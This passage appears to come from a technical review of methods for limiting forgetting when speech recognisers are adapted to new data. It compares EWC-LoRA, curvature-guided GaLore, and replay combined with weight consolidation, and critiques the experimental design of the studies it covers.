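$$L_{\text{new}}(B,A)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,(BA)_{ij}^2,$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the Fisher score of an entry in the full weight matrix. Training on each task has four steps:

1. Start a new adapter with $BA=0$.
2. Train $B$ and $A$ with the loss above.
3. Merge the adapter into the weights.
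4. Compute Fisher scores for the full matrices on the new task, and add them to 0.9 times the old scores.

EWC-LoRA uses the current merged weights as the anchor, so it needs no second copy of them, but it does need a score for every weight in the adapted layers. For OWSM, that means 244.8 million scores, or about 1 gigabyte at 32 bits each. Storing scores and anchors for the two thin matrices instead would take 74 megabytes. The optimiser still updates only the thin matrices.

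The table shows results on 100 classes of images, learned in ten tasks.

| Penalty | Final accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Plasticity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 87.6 | 98.9 |
| Fixed scores for the full matrix | 83.9 | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| Separate scores for the two thin matrices | 86.4 | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| Product, scores updated after each task | 87.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 |

Penalising the product improved accuracy by 1.5 points over separate penalties, mostly through better learning. The gain is modest compared with the benefit of using either penalty. Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor learning with fixed scores to noise from the frozen weights. A simpler explanation is that they computed those scores in advance from all ten tasks, including ones the model had yet to learn, so the penalty protected the weights that the new tasks needed to change, as in Wu's experiment with scores from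 the new domain.

The best $\lambda$ again depended on the method used to calculate the scores. It was 10,000,000 with the empirical Fisher and 100,000 with exact scores from 500 images, which gave slightly better accuracy.

These experiments tested only whether the model remembered the tasks it had learned since pretraining, not whether it kept its pretrained abilities. EWC-LoRA does not penalize the first adaptation because it has no scores from earlier data. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme had to add initial scores for OWSM, and they assumed that only English recordings were available. In the first Dutch sequence, the penalty prevented 63% of LoRA's rise in English WER and 62% of the rise in Spanish, but only 36% of the rise in German.

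German is the closest of the three to Dutch, so English scores probably miss many of the weights that German and Dutch share. *CGaLore* offers some support for this. After the first Dutch task, German WER rose by 41% of its original value when the method used curvature from English alone, and by 16% when it used curvature from English, German and Spanish.

The OWSM result may not be the best EWC-LoRA can do on speech, because Vander Eeckt and Van hamme took $\lambda$ from their 2021 experiments with a much smaller Dutch recogniser. They note that a stronger penalty might reduce forgetting further while slowing adaptation. The penalty did help balance the new tasks. WER on Dutch from the Netherlands was 25.8% at the end, lower than with any other single-model method. In the second sequence, WER on Belgian Dutch was 23.2% after training on the dialect, compared with 53.5% for plain LoRA.

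### Choosing directions by curvature

*CGaLore*, from September 2026, keeps LoRA's memory savings without making the total change low-rank. Its starting point, GaLore, computes the gradient $G$ for the full weight matrix but lets the optimiser work on a smaller version of it:

$$\tilde G=P^{\top}GR .$$

The columns of $P$ and $R$ are the strongest singular directions of a recent gradient. With 215 directions on each side, $\tilde G$ has 46,225 entries for a 768-by-768 layer. The optimiser turns $\tilde G$ into an update, which GaLore converts back to the full matrix size using $P$ and $R^{\top}$. Because the directions change every 200 steps, the sum of all updates can reach full rank.

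GaLore picks the directions most useful for the new speech, whatever they do to the old. *CGaLore* first filters the gradient with the same two curvature matrices as the inverse-Hessian correction:

$$G'=S^{-1}\,G\,Q^{-1},$$

and takes $P$ and $R$ from $G'$. Directions in which the old loss is steep become weak in $G'$ and tend to drop out. The filter only selects directions, and the optimiser then uses the ordinary gradient within them.

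In the earlier example with two weights, the old curvatures are 100 and 1, and the new gradient is the same for both weights, so the filtered direction is (0.01, 1). Training only along this direction solves the new task at about (0.002, 0.198) and raises the old loss by 0.02, compared with 0.505 for plain gradient descent.

On the two groups of non-native English speakers, *CGaLore* forgot as little as CSSVD but learned much more.

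| Method | Second group, WER (%) | Backward transfer | Average WER over all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.3 | −4.4 | 11.6 |
| LoRA | 2.6 | −11.9 | 17.8 |
| LoRA with averaging | 7.5 | −0.6 | 10.0 |
| BiLoRA | 3.1 | −2.5 | 10.4 |
| GaLore | 2.7 | −4.7 | 12.0 |
| CSSVD | 6.8 | −0.3 | 9.5 |
| *CGaLore* | 3.5 | −0.3 | 8.7 |

BiLoRA is the strongest method here that uses neither averaging nor curvature. It changes a sparse set of coefficients in a fixed Fourier basis, and the set is mostly different for each task. It caused much less forgetting than LoRA with about the same number of trained values, but more than *CGaLore*.

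On the Dutch sequence, adding curvature guidance to GaLore (CGaLore) improved backward transfer from −17.2 to −2.7. CSSVD led to slightly less forgetting, but CGaLore had a WER four points lower on Belgian Dutch, so its advantage over CSSVD lies mainly in learning the new speech.

The protection weakens only gradually as the amount of old speech falls below eight minutes per language. In the first adaptation to non-native English, results began to worsen at 50 seconds per language, but five seconds still prevented more than 60% of GaLore's forgetting.

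Restricting the input side of each layer reduced forgetting more than restricting the output side. In the same adaptation, with English curvature only, backward transfer was −0.2 when the method restricted just the input patterns and −2.2 when it restricted just the outputs. It therefore seems more important to preserve how the layers respond to common patterns in old speech than to limit what they can produce. This test covered only a change of accent, and a new language may place different demands on the output side.

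Training used at most 10.6 gigabytes of graphics card memory, compared with 10.9 for LoRA, and took 10% less time overall. Each optimiser step took almost 13 times as long as with LoRA, but the experiment ran only one step for every 16 small batches. With more frequent steps, the time advantage could disappear.

A LoRA adapter is compact, but the change made by *CGaLore* is not. A rank-20 adapter for OWSM takes about 37 megabytes, and a developer can store one for each domain and switch between them. Reversing a *CGaLore* adaptation requires a copy of all 244.8 million original weights, which takes about 1 gigabyte.

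## Replay and weight consolidation combined on a low-rank adapter

Experience replay changes the training data and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) changes the loss, so a developer can use both together. Chauhan and colleagues tested each method alone and the two combined on a low-rank (LoRA) adapter for Hindi telephone speech. Replay alone prevented just over half of the forgetting. Adding EWC prevented very little further forgetting and made recognition of the telephone speech slightly worse.

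### Twenty-four segments of telephone calls

The starting model, IndicWav2Vec, is a wav2vec 2.0 encoder pretrained on 40 Indian languages. The new speech comes from Gram Vaani, a 103-hour corpus of calls to rural health and farming helplines. Chauhan and colleagues divide it into 24 segments, each with about 1,600 recordings (roughly four hours). They train on each segment in turn for three epochs, which is only about 75 updates with batches of 64. The adapter changes only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. Training on one segment takes 25 minutes to an hour on a laptop.

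They measure forgetting on read Hindi speech from Kathbath, whose training recordings also supply part of the replay buffer, and from FLEURS, which is not used in training.

The combined loss is

$$L=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}[\ell]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the CTC loss, $\theta$ the numbers in the adapter and $\theta^{*}$ their values at the end of the previous segment. The scores $F_i$ use absolute gradients, and λ is 10, the value that worked best in their sweep. Their algorithm simply pools new and stored recordings, which makes $\gamma$ the share of new ones.

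The best buffer holds 300 telephone recordings and 300 from Kathbath. After each segment, the algorithm picks the buffer's telephone recordings from that segment. If this description is taken literally, each telephone recording stays in the buffer for only one segment. A second replay run stored 400 telephone recordings and none from Kathbath.

The table gives means over three seeds, with standard deviations for the segment-by-segment runs on the first two test sets. The last column shows what share of sequential LoRA's rise in Kathbath WER each method prevented.

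| Method | Telephone, WER (%) | Kathbath, WER (%) | FLEURS, WER (%) | Forgetting prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.71 | 11.59 | – | – |
| Sequential LoRA | 35.02 ± 0.08 | 17.41 ± 0.17 | 23.17 | 0% |
| EWC | 34.55 ± 0.38 | 16.36 ± 1.04 | 22.20 | 18% |
| Replay, telephone only | 34.24 ± 0.05 | 15.06 ± 0.09 | 21.09 | 40% |
| Replay, telephone and Kathbath | 34.11 ± 0.02 | 14.27 ± 0.02 | 20.36 | 54% |
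| Replay and EWC | 34.66 ± 0.07 | 14.15 ± 0.01 | 20.27 | 56% |
| LoRA on all calls at once, rank 16 | 34.90 | 20.25 | 26.35 | – |
| LoRA on all calls at once, rank 24 | 34.62 | 21.11 | 26.94 | – |
| Full fine-tuning on all calls at once | 30.90 | 22.88 | 28.21 | – |

Adding Kathbath recordings to the buffer lowered WER by 0.8 points on Kathbath and by 0.7 on FLEURS. The benefit therefore extended to read Hindi speech in general, although the added recordings also made the buffer 50% larger.

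Training on all the calls at once caused more forgetting than training on them in segments, with almost the same telephone WER. So the forgetting comes from the move from read speech to telephone calls, and dividing the calls into segments didn't make it worse. Because all 24 segments come from one corpus, this is a test of one large change of domain followed by much smaller changes between segments.

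Full fine-tuning learned the most and forgot the most. It reached 30.9% on the telephone speech, so the adapter must account for much of the "soft floor" of about 34% that an earlier version of the paper describes. That version attributes the floor to the mismatch between 8 kHz calls and a model built for 16 kHz audio.

### What the penalty protected

Chauhan and colleagues argue that EWC did worse because its penalty on weights does not account for acoustics, while replay trains the model on real speech. They also argue that adding EWC to a low-rank adapter restricts learning too much.

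The first explanation is doubtful, because EWC's scores are gradients computed on recordings and so reflect their acoustics. The problem is that when EWC ran alone, those recordings were all telephone speech. The scores start at zero, and after each segment the algorithm averages in new ones from that segment's training data. The anchor weights also came from the previous segment, so neither they nor the scores were based on the read Hindi on which the study measured forgetting. Wu's scores, computed on meetings, had the same weakness. EWC did better in *Personalization of End-to-end Speech Recognition On Mobile Devices For Named Entities*, where the anchor was the general model.

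The comparison between EWC and the best replay run is unequal because only the replay run used Kathbath recordings. Replay of telephone speech alone is a closer comparison, and it still prevented more forgetting than EWC, 40% against 18%.

The moving anchor is a further weakness, as a single weight shows. Let the telephone loss have curvature $b$ and its minimum at $\theta_B$, and let the replayed read speech add a loss with curvature $h$ and its minimum at $\theta_A$. If each segment trains until the combined loss reaches its minimum, the weight after segment $k$ satisfies

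$$\theta_k-\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda F}{b+h+\lambda F}\,\bigl(\theta_{k-1}-\hat\theta\bigr),\qquad \hat\theta=\frac{b\,\theta_B+h\,\theta_A}{b+h}.$$

The penalty changes how quickly the weight approaches $\hat\theta$, which does not depend on λ. If λF is nine times as large as $b+h$, the weight covers 10% of the remaining distance in each segment and 91% of the whole distance after 23 segments. Without replay, an anchor fixed at the original model would keep the weight at 10% of the distance permanently. Huszár's version of EWC also moves the anchor, but the penalty grows each time because it sums the scores, whereas Chauhan and colleagues average theirs.

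If this account is right, EWC here works much like a lower learning rate or shorter training. The combined run fits this, since the model learned slightly less telephone speech and forgot slightly less read Hindi than with replay alone. Its EWC scores covered some read Hindi because the training data included the replay buffer, but its anchor still moved with every segment. A replay run with a slightly lower learning rate would show whether the penalty adds anything else.

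There is also little sign that EWC and the adapter together restrict learning too much. With EWC alone, telephone WER was 34.55%, lower than with sequential LoRA and about the same as with a rank-24 adapter trained on all the calls at once. EWC raised WER only when added to replay, by about 0.6 points. The adapter itself raised it far more, ending 3.7 points behind full fine-tuning at rank 24.

### Unequal runs and uneven seeds

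The runs differ in adapter rank as well as in their protection against forgetting. Sequential LoRA used rank 16, while EWC and both kinds of replay used rank 24. When Chauhan and colleagues trained on all the calls at once, raising the rank from 16 to 24 lowered telephone WER by 0.3 points but increased Kathbath WER by 0.9 points. A sequential baseline at rank 24 would probably have forgotten more, so the shares in the table may be too low.

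The replay runs also used fewer new recordings from each segment. This could make replay look better at preventing forgetting than it is, because less training on new speech usually means less forgetting. Using fewer new recordings doesn't seem to have hurt learning, since both replay runs had a lower telephone WER than sequential LoRA, though the higher rank may have helped. A rank-24 baseline with the same number of new recordings would show how much each difference matters.

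The result for EWC alone is also uncertain because its standard deviation on Kathbath is 1.04 points, compared with at most 0.17 for the other segment-by-segment runs. With three seeds, its advantage of 1.05 points over sequential LoRA is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The earlier version of the paper gave a Kathbath WER of 15.15% for EWC and 17.50% for sequential LoRA. By those figures, EWC prevented about 40% of the forgetting, more than twice the share in the latest version.

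The wide spread across seeds most likely comes from the adapter's random starting values. Chauhan and colleagues attribute it to sensitivity to λ, but λ was 10 for every seed, so it can't explain the differences between them. Their algorithm penalises the two thin matrices separately, and the penalty's effect depends on the particular values in each matrix. When they added replay, the spread almost disappeared.

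EWC's results can also vary widely between runs without an adapter. Kordt and colleagues trained all of a small Whisper model, and on the Malaysian speech EWC's standard deviation was 0.47 points, compared with 0.18 or less for the other methods. On audiobooks, however, its spread was no wider than replay's. When On and Beigi adapted Whisper to earnings calls, the standard deviation on the new calls was 4.9 points with EWC and 1.7 with plain fine-tuning. A single run is therefore weak evidence for or against EWC, at least for how well a model learns new speech.

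### The price of adding EWC to replay

The fairest comparison in the Hindi study is between two-source replay with and without EWC, because the rank, learning rate and buffer were the same. Adding EWC lowered WER by 0.12 points on Kathbath and raised it by 0.55 points on telephone speech. Both differences are large compared with the variation between seeds, so they are probably real. WER on FLEURS fell by 0.09 points, which could be chance.

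The combination makes about one fewer error per thousand words of read Hindi, but five or six more per thousand words of telephone calls. It would make fewer errors overall only if read Hindi accounted for more than about 83% of the words the system transcribes. It is therefore a poor choice for a helpline, and it also requires tuning the penalty's λ. A developer who wanted to retain slightly more accuracy on read Hindi could first try adding Kathbath recordings to the buffer, since a larger and more varied buffer lowered WER on all three test sets.

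Chauhan and colleagues draw a different lesson from the conflict between the two methods. They make λ negative, so that the loss rewards movement in the weights with high scores. They also try a schedule:

- λ is zero for the first four segments, which leaves replay alone.
- It falls gradually to −10 by segment 19.
- At segment 20 it jumps to +10, and it then rises to +18 by the last segment.

| Replay combined with | Telephone, WER (%) | Kathbath, WER (%) | FLEURS, WER (%) |
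|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 34.11 | 14.27 | 20.36 |
| λ = 10 | 34.66 | 14.15 | 20.27 |
| Negative λ | 34.19 | 14.80 | 20.78 |
| Scheduled λ | 34.17 | 14.32 | 20.44 |

They describe the negative penalty as reinforcing the learning that replay drives. The model did learn more telephone speech with the negative penalty than with the positive one, but the same was true of replay without any penalty, which also had a lower WER than the negative penalty on all three test sets. The negative penalty beat plain replay only on character error rate for the telephone calls, at 14.06% against 14.22%. The schedule came close to plain replay but didn't beat its WER on any test set. The simplest reading is that removing the positive penalty helped and reversing it added nothing useful.

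The one-weight formula also shows a risk of using a negative λ. If $|\lambda|F$ is more than half of $b+h$, each segment overshoots the destination by more than the previous one did. If it exceeds $b+h$, the loss has no minimum, and only the short training keeps the weight from growing without limit. Chauhan and colleagues leave the theoretical limits of negative penalties to future work.

### Other combinations

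Mi and colleagues had already combined the two methods in 2020 for their dialogue system, where EWC helped a great deal. They trained a small recurrent network on six domains in turn and stored either 250 or 500 examples in all. The table shows the share of missing or redundant details in the replies, averaged over the sequence and six orders of the domains.

| Detail errors (%) | 250 stored examples | 500 stored examples |
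|---|---|---|
| Replay | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Replay with an equal penalty on all weights | 14.9 | 10.5 |
| Replay with EWC | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Joint training | 4.3 | 4.3 |

EWC nearly halved the errors with the smaller buffer and cut them by about a third with the larger one. The equal penalty made results worse, so the importance scores mattered. In a separate test with one starting domain, the full method had an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 6.4% for the penalty without replay.

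Several differences could explain why EWC helped here and not with Hindi. Mi and colleagues computed the scores on stored examples from all the earlier domains, so the penalty protected the abilities they later tested. They also changed λ with the vocabulary of each domain. They trained for up to 100 epochs per domain, which is long enough for a network to memorise a few hundred examples, and a penalty can limit that kind of overfitting. The Hindi adapter trained for only three epochs per segment, so it probably had less overfitting for a penalty to prevent.

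No other speech study seems to have tested EWC and replay together. Kordt and colleagues tested them separately. Pham and colleagues combined EWC with a small set of weights for each language but stored no recordings. *An Investigation of the Combination of Rehearsal and Knowledge Distillation* (2022) comes closest. It studies systems that extract the meaning of spoken commands, and adds distillation to replay by training the new model to match either the old model's outputs or its internal features. It tests this on the stored recordings alone and on stored and new recordings together.

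Two recent studies of text models have a better-matched design, although they too test the methods one at a time. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), replay and EWC draw on the same held-out part of the pretraining corpus. This data makes up 10% to 30% of the fine-tuning text for replay, while EWC computes its scores on 100 batches of it and uses the pretrained weights as the anchor. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) also computes EWC's scores on general text of the kind the method is meant to preserve, and argues that the reference a method uses limits what it can preserve.

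The Hindi experiment could use this design without collecting new speech. The 300 Kathbath recordings in the buffer could supply the scores before the first segment, and the original model could remain the anchor throughout. Because the adapter starts at zero, this would mean penalising the product of its two matrices, as Zheng and colleagues do, and keeping the adapter separate from the original weights until the last segment.
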